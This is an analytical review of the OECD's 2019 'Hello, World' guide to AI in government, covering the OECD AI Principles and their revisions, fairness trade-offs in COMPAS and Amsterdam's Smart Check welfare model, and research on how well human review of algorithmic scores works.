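# "Hello, World": the 2019 OECD advice on trustworthy government AI by Jamie Berryhill and co-authors

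## The report, its authors and the OECD AI Principles

*Hello, World*, by Berryhill, Kok Heang and colleagues, is a 184-page guide to artificial intelligence (AI) for government officials new to the subject. The Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI) published it on 21 November 2019. OPSI is a unit of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets non-binding standards and compares its members' policies. The title refers to the program that people learning to code traditionally write first.

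The guide is number 36 in a series of OECD working papers on public governance, and it is not binding. Its first three chapters define AI, explain the main techniques and describe how governments were using them. At the time, the OECD counted 50 countries (including the European Union as one) that had launched or planned a national AI strategy, and 36 of those strategies dealt with the public sector. Chapter 4 contains the advice, and an annex adds seven case studies.

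The work took ten months and included a seven-week public consultation. Berryhill, Kok Heang and colleagues report in *Report Launch*, the blog post announcing the final version, that OPSI received about 1,500 comments from more than 75 individuals and organisations. The text changed a good deal between August and November. The summary in the 1 August consultation draft of the OECD's *Hello, World* (2019) had four groups of advice; the final one has six, with new groups on diverse teams and on preparing for future change. The final version also adds "unbiased" to the draft's advice that governments secure "sufficient, quality data". Another edit made the advice less strict, from saying that governments "must" determine whether AI is the best solution to a problem to saying that they "should generally" do so.

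Berryhill's name comes first on the cover, but the acknowledgements list four drafters: Kévin Kok Heang and Berryhill of OPSI; Rob Clogher, who was studying for an executive master's in public administration at New York University and University College London; and Keegan McBride, who managed a government AI lab at Tallinn University of Technology. Two more OPSI staff, Piret Tõnurist and Alex Roberts, contributed heavily to the part of chapter 4 about the future. The acknowledgements do not credit any other part to particular people, so readers cannot attribute the advice on bias or accountability to any one of the four drafters.

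Berryhill worked for the US government before joining the OECD, according to the OECD's staff profile *Jamie Berryhill*. The first job was at the Government Accountability Office, reviewing fraud and abuse in government programmes for Congress. The next was at the White House Office of Management and Budget, as chief of policy for the US Chief Information Officer, covering how agencies govern technology and pay to modernise it. At the OECD, Berryhill was innovation lead at OPSI before moving to OECD.AI, the organisation's online observatory of AI policy, to work on foresight, generative AI and a database of national policies. The US years may explain some of the report's examples, such as a federal fund for replacing outdated government technology.

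### Six groups of advice and a framework

The summary of Berryhill and colleagues sorts the advice into six groups:

1. Give support and clear direction, and leave room to experiment. Leaders should set a strategy and principles, back experiments openly and create places, such as labs, where staff can try things out.
2. Bring in varied perspectives. Teams should mix professions (lawyers and policy analysts as well as developers) and people of different backgrounds, races and genders.
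3. Develop a trustworthy, fair and accountable approach. This covers legal and ethical frameworks, attention to the people whom a system affects, a clear role for humans, explanations of results and open accountability structures.
4. Collect, share and use good data ethically, with protection for privacy and security and steps to reduce bias.
5. Secure the means: money, skills, outside partners, suitable procurement and infrastructure.
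6. Prepare for larger changes to come, by exploring possible futures while governments can still shape the technology.

The question of whether AI suits the problem comes before all six, and chapter 4 covers it in a separate section.

The chapter closes with a three-column framework that turns the advice into an outline for a government AI strategy. Under "baseline", a government takes stock of its skills, data, existing projects, laws and public attitudes, and identifies specific problems that AI might help to solve. It also defines the exact decision that AI would make or support, and considers whom a failure would hurt. "Objectives" covers the goals that AI should serve and the principles that will govern its use. "Approaches" covers concrete actions, from recruitment plans to safeguards against bias. The authors warn against working through the columns in order, and advise governments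 to develop the parts together and keep revising them.

### The five Principles

Six months before the report came out, the OECD's member countries had agreed on a standard for AI, and chapter 4 reprints a summary of it. The standard is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019 and which the OECD describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its core is a set of five values-based principles, known as the OECD AI Principles:

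- *Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.* AI should benefit people and the planet.
- *Human rights and democratic values.* AI should respect these and the rule of law, which includes treating people fairly and protecting their privacy. Systems need safeguards, such as the possibility of human intervention.
- *Transparency and explainability.* People should know when they are dealing with AI, and should be able to understand its results and challenge them.
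- *Robustness, security and safety.* Systems should work properly throughout their life, under foreseeable misuse as well as normal use.
- *Accountability.* The organisations and individuals that develop, deploy or operate a system answer for its proper functioning.

These principles apply to "AI actors", the OECD's term for anyone who plays an active part in the life of an AI system. A tax office that runs a fraud-detection model is an AI actor, and so is the company that built it. The Recommendation also contains five recommendations for governments as policymakers. It advises them to invest in AI research and development, foster an ecosystem in which AI can grow, shape a governance and policy environment that enables AI, build human capacity and prepare for changes in the labour market, and co-operate internationally.

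Chapter 4 does not match its advice to the Principles item by item. Compared by subject, the two line up roughly as follows.

| Advice in chapter 4 | Counterpart in the Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Understand people's needs and check that AI creates public value | Principle: inclusive growth and well-being |
| Build diverse and inclusive teams | Principle: human rights and democratic values (diversity, fairness) |
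| Guard against bias; protect privacy; define the role of humans | Principle: human rights and democratic values |
| Explain results to the people affected | Principle: transparency and explainability |
| Monitor systems after launch | Principles: robustness and safety; accountability |
| Create open accountability structures | Principle: accountability |
| Set direction and make room for experiments | Recommendation: governance and policy environment |
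| Train and recruit staff | Recommendation: human capacity |
| Design procurement that works for AI | None |
| Secure funding for government projects | None; the nearest recommendation concerns research and development |

The table has gaps at the bottom because neither the Principles nor the recommendations cover how a ministry should buy one system for one office. The Principles describe what a good system looks like for everyone who builds or runs AI, and the recommendations cover how governments should steer AI across a whole economy. The accountability principle applies to the ministry once the system is running, but it gives no guidance on the contract. The report therefore adds most to the standard through its advice on procurement and budgets.

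Robustness, security and safety make up one of the five Principles, but chapter 4 devotes little space to them. Apart from the advice on monitoring, there is mainly one sentence calling for systems that are "technically robust, safe and secure". The closing framework lists fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy and individual autonomy as the principles that a government should announce, but it omits safety, so an official who worked from the framework alone could miss it.

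### Why principles are not enough

Berryhill and colleagues think that a government's commitment to principles is likely to be "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for using AI effectively. Principles will have their full effect on behaviour only if they are specific enough to act on and governments build them into the processes and institutions through which they make decisions.

The principle of fairness does not specify what a project manager should do. A rule that no system may go live until someone has completed a risk questionnaire sets a task and a deadline, and produces a document that others can check. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the report's first example, works this way. The authors want such procedures in place at the design stage, because repairs cost more once a system is in use. After launch they want monitoring, especially of systems that influence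 who receives public resources or otherwise significantly affect people's lives.

In 2019 this argument was sensible but had little proof behind it. Chapter 4 supports it with examples of governments that had written procedures or set up oversight bodies, but offers no measurements of whether those procedures improved decisions. The wording of the Principles lends the argument some support. In the current text of the Recommendation, the OECD asks AI actors to give plain information about the factors and logic behind a result "where feasible and useful". Unless a procedure settles what is feasible and useful for a refused visa or a stopped benefit, the office that made the decision will probably decide that too.

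The OECD has since taken much the same view of its own standard. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post about the 2024 revision, says that "The Principles alone cannot shape trustworthy AI". It argues that because the Principles are not binding, countries with different cultures and economies can adapt them at a manageable pace. By then 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed them. But the post concedes that the outcome depends on how those jurisdictions write the Principles into their own strategies and regulations.

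### The 2024 revision and the 2025 framework

The OECD has changed the Recommendation twice since the report came out. In November 2023 it revised the definition of an AI system. The 2019 definition, which the report uses, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. The new one also allows for implicit objectives and for systems that keep changing after deployment, and it adds "content" to the list of outputs. The OECD wanted to make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), including a chatbot that drafts letters to benefit claimants.

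The second revision, in May 2024, kept the five principles but changed the content of several. According to the OECD's list of changes, the Principles now cover misinformation, misuse, use outside a system's intended purpose, and environmental sustainability. They also set out more clearly what information AI actors should provide. People must be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. Responsible business conduct now includes co-operation with suppliers of AI knowledge and resources, which brings the Principles closer to procurement, though they are still far from specifying contract terms.

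The change that matters most for the report's advice is that the OECD expanded its text on traceability and risk management and moved it under accountability. The 2019 summary had put continual risk assessment under robustness, which made it seem like a job for engineers. Moving it to accountability makes the organisation answerable for it. Berryhill and colleagues had already treated it that way, since they listed risk management among the things that transparency and accountability depend on.

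The advice for governments has also had successors. In October 2024 the OECD and UNESCO's *G7 Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024) set out to help officials turn principles into policies, drawing on a 21-question survey of the G7 countries. A fuller reworking followed in 2025 as a chapter of a larger OECD report, *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. That chapter, the OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI*, presents a Framework for Trustworthy AI in Government with three pillars:

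- *Enablers* are the things a government needs before it can use AI well: governance, data, digital infrastructure, skills, investment, procurement and partnerships.
- *Guardrails* are the rules and checks: binding and non-binding policies, transparency, risk management and oversight.
- *Engagement* means involving citizens, civil servants and users, and working with other countries.

Much of this is the 2019 advice rearranged. The old fifth group, which covered money, skills, partners, procurement and infrastructure, is now five separate enablers. Most of the "trustworthy, fair and accountable" group has become guardrails, but its advice to keep working with the people affected is now under engagement. Whether AI suits the problem is now covered under governance, where the OECD cites the 2019 report and repeats its warning about people who start with a solution and then look for a problem.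 Preparing for future change, previously a group of its own, is now a general instruction at the start of the chapter.

Two of the differences go beyond arrangement. The 2019 report called for "legal, ethical and technical frameworks" together, whereas the new framework separates binding rules from guidance, so that an official can see which of the two a government has. The OECD also tells governments that they may build up in stages, according to their capacity. "Hello, World" had admitted that the number of considerations "may seem overwhelming", and a staged approach addresses that problem better than another list would.

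### The 2025 OECD survey

The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) gives figures on how far governments have followed the advice. The figures come from the Survey on Digital Government 3.0 (the 2025 OECD survey), which covers 36 OECD member countries and the period from 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2024. Germany and the United States did not take part. The lack of US data is a drawback here because the 2019 report took so many of its examples from US federal practice.

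The OECD designed the survey around its own policy frameworks, governments supplied the answers, and Berryhill is one of the twelve people who drafted the Outlook's chapters, so the survey is not an outside check on the advice. It is still the broadest comparison available, and many of its results are unflattering to the governments that responded.

In the OECD's chapter on AI, *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 35 of the 36 countries use AI in government, which shows how ordinary it has become. This is a low threshold, because a country counts if it uses AI in at least one of four areas: internal processes, public services, policymaking and oversight. Nearly all the countries also have a strategy for AI in government. Only Canada, Mexico and Switzerland lacked one during the survey period, and Canada and Switzerland had published theirs by the end of 2025. Canada's case is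 a reason to be careful with the strategy figure. Berryhill and colleagues chose Canada to show how principles become procedure, and it had its Directive years before it had a strategy.

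## Deciding whether to use AI, preparing the data and guarding against bias

In Chapter 4, Berryhill and colleagues ask officials to begin with the people who will use a service or be affected by it. They want staff to spend time with these people, test prototypes on them and record what they are trying to do. The report's example is Accurx, a British start-up that planned to use machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) to improve how doctors prescribe antibiotics. The company found a more effective business in sending text messages that got more patients to attend their appointments.

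Once the need is clear, officials should break the service into tasks and ask which of them AI could do better. The report expects well-designed AI to out-predict people under three conditions:

- Many indicators interact, so that a person would struggle to weigh them all.
- There is a large volume of stable, representative data. A model learns from past cases and will go wrong if future ones look different.
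- The predictions are routine. A model has little to learn from if the event is rare.

Processing customs declarations probably meets these conditions, because thousands arrive in the same format. Forecasting how a new kind of benefit will affect employment does not, because there are no earlier cases.

The report adds a test from the government of New South Wales in Australia, because predicting well is not enough to justify a system. The test covers whether the system is *viable* given the limits of the technology, whether it is *valuable* to the community as well as to the agency and can produce fair outcomes, and whether AI is *vital*, meaning that the plan would be unworkable without it.

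Requiring AI to be literally "vital" would rule out many projects. Switzerland, for example, was piloting an algorithm that places refugees where they are most likely to find work. "Hello, World" cites an estimate that it could raise employment by 40% to 70%, but officials had been placing refugees without it, so the plan could work without AI. Asking whether AI is vital makes more sense as a way to get officials to compare it with something simpler first, as Accurx ended up doing.

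The three conditions are also less useful for generative AI, because they concern prediction. In the OECD's 2025 survey, 20 of 36 countries used generative systems to support staff with tasks such as drafting and searching. An official considering buying a drafting tool would get more from the New South Wales questions.

### Experiment or wait

A project that passes these tests still needs controls, but "Hello, World" advises officials not to wait until the controls are perfect. Ideal rules take a long time to write, and the public goes without the benefits in the meantime. Even good controls will not eliminate the risk. Officials' current decisions are unlikely to be fully accurate or unbiased either, so waiting harms people too. The paper also warns that careless habits may take hold if nobody experiments openly.

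The same chapter also gives reasons for caution. A system that looks for benefit fraud can do the most harm to the people least able to defend themselves, who may struggle to get redress when it wrongly flags them as rule-breakers. "Hello, World" says that if an office has no way to reduce a system's bias, using the system will be hard to justify. As a compromise, it suggests a sandbox, a trial with a time limit or a cap on participants, in which a government may relax some rules. Estonia, Lithuania and Finland were planning sandboxes for public-sector AI.

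The comparison with existing decisions is a good argument, but an office can use it only if it knows how good those decisions are. Berryhill and colleagues tell governments to settle the trade-off according to "relative costs and benefits", but most governments still lack the figures. In its 2025 survey, the OECD found that only 10 of 36 countries measured any impact of their AI uses, financial or otherwise. Half of the 36 said they used evidence of potential savings when deciding to adopt AI. At least eight countries therefore adopt AI partly for savings that they do not measure afterwards.

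### Preparing the data

Much of the advice on data in "Hello, World" is about routine preparation. Staff have to find missing values, entries in the wrong format and figures that cannot be right, then work out how each error arose before fixing it. The report cites a survey in which data scientists spent up to 60% of their time on such work. An office also has to make sure that the data will keep arriving in the same form. If another department stops collecting a field that a model depends on, the office may have to cancel the project, so the report recommends catalogues that list which systems use which data.

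Clean data can still be unrepresentative. In 2009, 96% of the participants in studies that search the whole genome for links to disease were of European ancestry, and in 2016 the figure was still 81%. A health service that built a tool on those studies would have much less information about patients of other ancestries.

Privacy law limits what an office may do about such gaps. The report singles out "purpose limitation" in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, in force since May 2018. An organisation that collected data by consent, or because a law required it, needs new consent or a new legal basis to process them beyond what the original consent or law covers. Governments collect much of their data under legal requirements, so this rule will often apply to them. For example, an office may not be allowed to train a fraud model on suitable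 records it already holds.

Privacy rules can make unfairness harder to detect, because checking whether a system treats ethnic groups equally requires knowing people's ethnicity, which those rules protect.

### Kinds of bias and their remedies

"Bias" can mean several faults, which need different fixes. *Statistical bias* is a consistent error in one direction. The report's example is a model that overprices every house by EUR 1,000, an error its developers can correct before launch. *Sampling bias* arises when the data cover some groups better than others, as in the genome studies. The fix is to collect data on the people who are missing.

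Berryhill and colleagues also describe the bias that arises when data accurately record past decisions that were unfair. Researchers usually call this *historical bias*. More data of the same kind will not help, because they will contain the same unfairness. Amazon's experimental recruitment tool, for example, learned from records of a male-dominated field and marked down applications that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

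"Hello, World" recommends that an office have a way, from the design stage, to monitor outcomes by ethnicity, gender, income, disability and age. Teams should be diverse so that someone notices what a uniform group would miss, and peers should review the work. Developers can improve the data, build in adjustments and remove "variables that cause bias".

Removing variables is the weakest item on this list, as the Amazon case shows. A model learns which patterns in the data go with past results. If past recruiters favoured men, deleting the gender column leaves that preference in the results, and the model will use other columns that predict it, such as a women's college or a women's club. Postcodes can stand in for ethnicity in the same way. Deleting the column may even make matters worse, because the office can no longer use it to test the outcomes. The report's main text does not explain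 this. A table it reprints from other researchers does advise removing stand-ins (or "proxies") too, but a developer who removed everything correlated with gender or ethnicity might have little left to predict with.

### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

The report's longest example of bias comes from US courts, where some judges use software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It describes an analysis by ProPublica, a US non-profit newsroom, of Northpointe's COMPAS software in Broward County, Florida. The analysis found that the software often overrated the risk from black defendants and underrated the risk from white ones.

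ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the error rates. Its reporters compared the scores of 7,214 defendants with their records over the following two years, treating a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black people and 23% of white people had scored 5 or more. Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated 28% of black people and 48% of white people as low risk.

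Northpointe replied that the tool was fair because a given rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending, whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica's own tables largely support this. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. ProPublica answered that this may satisfy the judges who use the scores, but that the tool looks very different to defendants it wrongly labels as future criminals.

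Both sides had their sums right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two kinds of fairness cannot normally hold together, because one equation ties them to each other:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool wrongly flags.
- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
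- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. Northpointe's defence was that this is equal across groups.
- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.

A tool could have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 50% reoffend. The tool flags 325 of those 500 people and, because only 60% of its flags are right, also flags about 217 of the 500 who do not reoffend, or 43%. In the second group, 30% reoffend. The tool flags 195 of those 300 people and 130 of the 700 who do not reoffend, or 19%. People who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged if they are in the first group, although the tool is equally reliable for both groups by Northpointe's standard. Its developers could lower the first group's rate of wrong flags to 19% at the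 same PPV, but the tool would then miss 72% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%.

The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and Chouldechova found that raising the cut-off for "high risk" still left a large imbalance in errors.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Chouldechova used the same data, so the base rates of 51% and 39% are probably too high as well. The error barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, and the equation only requires the base rates to differ. A more serious problem is that "reoffending" here means a new arrest. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates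 contain historical bias, and a tool that predicts arrests accurately will reproduce that bias.

So an office has to choose a measure, and the right choice depends on what a flag leads to. If a flag brings a harsher penalty, the false positive rate deserves most weight, but if it brings extra support, missing someone may be worse. Berryhill and colleagues say that the choice involves trade-offs and that technical staff must not make it alone, since it has to reflect citizens' interests and values, but they do not say which measure to choose. Their advice is sound, but an official could read the report without learning that the measures can be incompatible, even though Chouldechova's paper had been available for more than two years when the report was published. The report's account of the US scores also leaves out Northpointe's reply.

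The explanation of the terms on page 65 also contains mistakes. The table of possible errors is correct, but the examples below it, about a model that predicts whether someone will travel by car or by public transport, are muddled. The example of a false positive is a citizen who drives after the model predicted they would not. If the model is meant to detect driving, that is a false negative. The example of a false negative is a citizen who does not take public transport after the model predicted they would, which is the same event when there are only two ways to travel. Further down, "Hello, World" classes a wrong prediction about a healthy patient as a false negative (it is a false positive) and calls it less significant. That may be reasonable in medicine, but in fraud detection a false positive harms the person wrongly flagged.

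### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took nearly all the precautions the report recommends, whether or not its officials had read the report. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the model with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is their joint account, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the statistics.

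Flagged applicants were not automatically rejected, but investigators could ask for their bank statements, summon them and visit their homes, and their payments could arrive late. The city found no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations. It hoped Smart Check would find more errors with fewer investigations, and forecast savings of €2.4 million a year.

The national childcare benefits scandal and Rotterdam's welfare algorithm had given Amsterdam reason to be careful. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the Rotterdam algorithm ranked welfare recipients on such things as clothing and fluency in Dutch. Amsterdam chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid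 proxies such as postcodes. They also carried out impact assessments, consulted outside experts and had staff check every case the model flagged.

They also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. Its comments led the city to drop age and use fewer variables, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone through an algorithm was "disproportionate". The people most affected had thus answered no to the New South Wales question about value to the community, but the city went ahead with the project.

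It first tested the model on real applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports calculated several fairness measures for this original version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group whom the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
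| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and Dutch applicants by the last, which is 1 − PPV. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and about 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data warranted investigation, so Chouldechova's equation applies. The city had chosen the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly. By that measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

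Leaving out nationality had therefore not prevented bias by nationality. The city next tried reweighting the training data. Among past applications that had warranted investigation, developers gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western nationalities. They did the opposite for applications that had not warranted investigation. The gap in wrong flags almost closed, but the gap in the last measure grew, as expected from the equation. Lighthouse Reports also found that full-time parents fared worse than before. The city had missed this because it had not tested for parenthood, and monitoring by group reveals bias only in the groups that are checked.

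In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city said that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost every sensitive characteristic, and was better at picking out the right applications. In a live pilot with nearly 1,600 applications in mid-2023, the model flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Chance may explain part of the reversal, because the pilot had so few applications.

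Part of the explanation is that the training data did not meet the report's own condition that data be representative. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population. That probably made the model flag too many cases, which a higher threshold could have fixed. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The evidence is limited because privacy law required the city to run the newsroom's tests itself and return only totals, and because the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

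The project team wanted another 12 months, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that it would have been very difficult to justify a system with "enormous bias". The city estimated that the work had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. About four years of careful work had not produced a fair or effective model, but testing by group gave the city grounds to stop before the system became routine. In May 2026 NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

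Amsterdam had also tested its human process for bias, which few offices do. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the pilot ended, the city went back to that process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out to the Pulitzer Center's reporters that going back was also a decision to use a method with its own biases. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

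## Deciding who answers for a decision and how it is explained

Amsterdam's pilot ended because one official had the authority to stop it and had to defend that choice to the council. Berryhill and colleagues want government offices to establish in advance who may decide how to deploy AI, who is responsible for each decision and whom these people answer to. An office should also define the job of any official who works alongside the system, tell the public in simple terms which rules apply, and give the people affected a voice and a way to appeal.

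For dealings with the public, the report's fullest model is guidance from Etalab, the French prime minister's task force for open data. It gives agencies six duties:

- *Acknowledgement.* Tell the people concerned that the agency uses an algorithm.
- *General explanation.* Explain clearly how the algorithm works.
- *Individual explanation.* Explain a particular result to the person who received it.
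- *Justification.* Give the reasons for using an algorithm, and for choosing this one.
- *Publication.* Publish the source code and documentation, and say whether an outside party built the algorithm.
- *Contestation.* Provide ways to discuss the process and appeal against it.

Suppose that software cuts a family's housing benefit. A general explanation might be that the software compares declared income with tax records. An individual explanation might be that it mistook a single payment in March for a monthly one, which gives the family a specific error to appeal against. France has put part of this into law. According to the OECD, the French code on relations between the public and the administration obliges agencies to disclose and explain algorithm-driven decisions to the people affected.

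It is hard to name the person responsible for a decision. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, compared 16 sets of guidelines and described a personnel officer who uses software to rank job applicants. Managers have encouraged the officer to use it for every post, allowed little time for anything else and provided poor training. The officer can honestly explain why the software seemed the best option, but does not know that it is unsuited to this post. A rejected applicant may be entitled to an answer from the officer but not from the managers or the developer, whose choices mattered more.

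The report's advice helps here because it covers who decided to deploy the system as well as who took the individual decision. Loi and Spielkamp also treat liability to sanctions, in a broad sense that includes blame, as part of accountability. Berryhill and colleagues do not mention sanctions in their section on accountability structures, so an office could follow it and still not know what consequences anyone would face when a system goes wrong.

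### Human review

Berryhill and colleagues expect governments to want a human in the loop (an official who reviews or makes the decision that a system recommends) in most cases and perhaps all. These officials need to know their precise role and authority, how the system works and where it is weak, so they can spot anomalies. To help define the role, the report reprints a diagram designed for armed conflict, but the diagram is of limited use to civilian agencies such as a benefits office.

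When discussing the difficulty of explaining decisions, the report warns that human review will not fully remove the risk and will add to the cost, especially at scale. But Berryhill and colleagues largely assume that a knowledgeable reviewer with real authority will catch the system's mistakes.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, challenged that assumption. Of the 41 policy documents Green surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. An agency can get round a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp the results. Discretion helps only if people know when to overrule the software, and most of the research Green reviewed suggests they choose badly. Police in London judged matches from live facial recognition to be correct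 at three times the true rate. US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. None of the policies defined "meaningful" input.

Green's other objection, a political one, is that a reviewer makes a faulty system look safe and then takes the blame for its errors in place of the agency or the vendor.

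An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, supports much of this. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. About a third worked without AI. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans.

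Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those without AI favoured women, whereas those with the generic AI favoured men, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The on-screen explanation also gave a mark for each characteristic, so they could see the software marking women down.

However, even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. The participants were not public officials and only a few euros were at stake, so the size of the effects may differ in a welfare office. In the EU Policy Lab's summary of the study, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Centre recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance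 and possible biases.

The effort required to disagree also affects how often people override AI suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. An office that requires a written justification for every override, but none for agreement, will probably get few overrides.

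### When review works

Green's view that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably now looks too sweeping. For *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in a US child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers had minutes to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In randomly selected cases, they could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children in those cases, although the teams did not investigate a larger share of families.

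The workers did not simply follow the score. They decided as a group and had information that the algorithm lacked. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score saved them from digging through a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. Gaps in harm between ethnic and income groups roughly halved, but these estimates were not statistically significant.

The trial is good evidence that a score can help people decide. It is weaker evidence that people correct a score's mistakes, because legal and practical obstacles ruled out letting the algorithm decide any cases alone. Grimon and Mills had to estimate how it would have done on its own, and concluded that workers and the algorithm together probably did better.

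A similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado, seems to have had much less effect. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of 41 meetings about 207 reports, with the score available for a random subset. They found only two instances of workers changing a decision because of a high score. Workers noticed very high and very low scores, but discounted middling ones and those that contradicted their own assessment, often because they thought the algorithm gave too much weight to old records. These teams were not rubber-stamping the scores, but a county might reasonably question whether the tool was worth the money.

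The most awkward result for assigning accountability comes from Swiss job centres. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, analysed a 2013–14 experiment with 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers in the canton of Fribourg. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the caseworkers saw an algorithm's prediction of how long the person would be unemployed. The canton wanted them to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment, but they gave more to people who were predicted to find work quickly.

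Arni and Körtner argue that the prediction gave supervisors a benchmark. If an "easy" client stayed unemployed, the caseworker would look at fault, so caseworkers focused on those clients to avoid blame. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. If it is right, making officials answerable for results drew help away from the people who needed it most.

An office therefore has to test both the software and how real staff and supervisors work with it. Green proposes a similar requirement, under which an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it in high-stakes decisions, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and then obtain approval after public review. The child protection trial suggests that agencies can obtain such evidence, at least if they have enough cases.

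### Explaining a result

Accountability also depends on being able to explain why a system produced a given result. This is difficult because AI can predict from correlations without a theory of why they hold. For example, a model may learn that people who move house often are more likely to receive the wrong benefit, without containing a reason an official could give a claimant.

Berryhill and colleagues say a government can deal with this by building AI that is explainable by design, at extra cost. They quote a view that explanations of the kind the law already expects from people should "often be technically feasible but may sometimes be practically onerous". They also mention a Google method for finding out which concepts affect a neural network's output, such as stripes when it identifies a zebra. Explainability does not guarantee fairness, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check.

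The alternative is to keep a human in the loop who can give reasons for the final decision. This takes staff time, and the office still has to explain the software. *Hello, World* says that if an algorithm's output affects an official's decision, both the official and the public should be able to understand why the algorithm made its recommendation.

In 2019 lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to such an explanation. "Hello, World" noted the disagreement and advised governments to try to explain decisions anyway. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since settled much of the dispute in two cases about credit scores.

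In the earlier case, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court considered whether giving someone a score can itself be a decision. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing", and Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the ruling as the Court's first interpretation of that article. According to Boardman and Lölfing's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, the Court held that the agency makes an automated decision when lenders rely heavily on its score. The Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), adds that the law allows scoring only under certain conditions.

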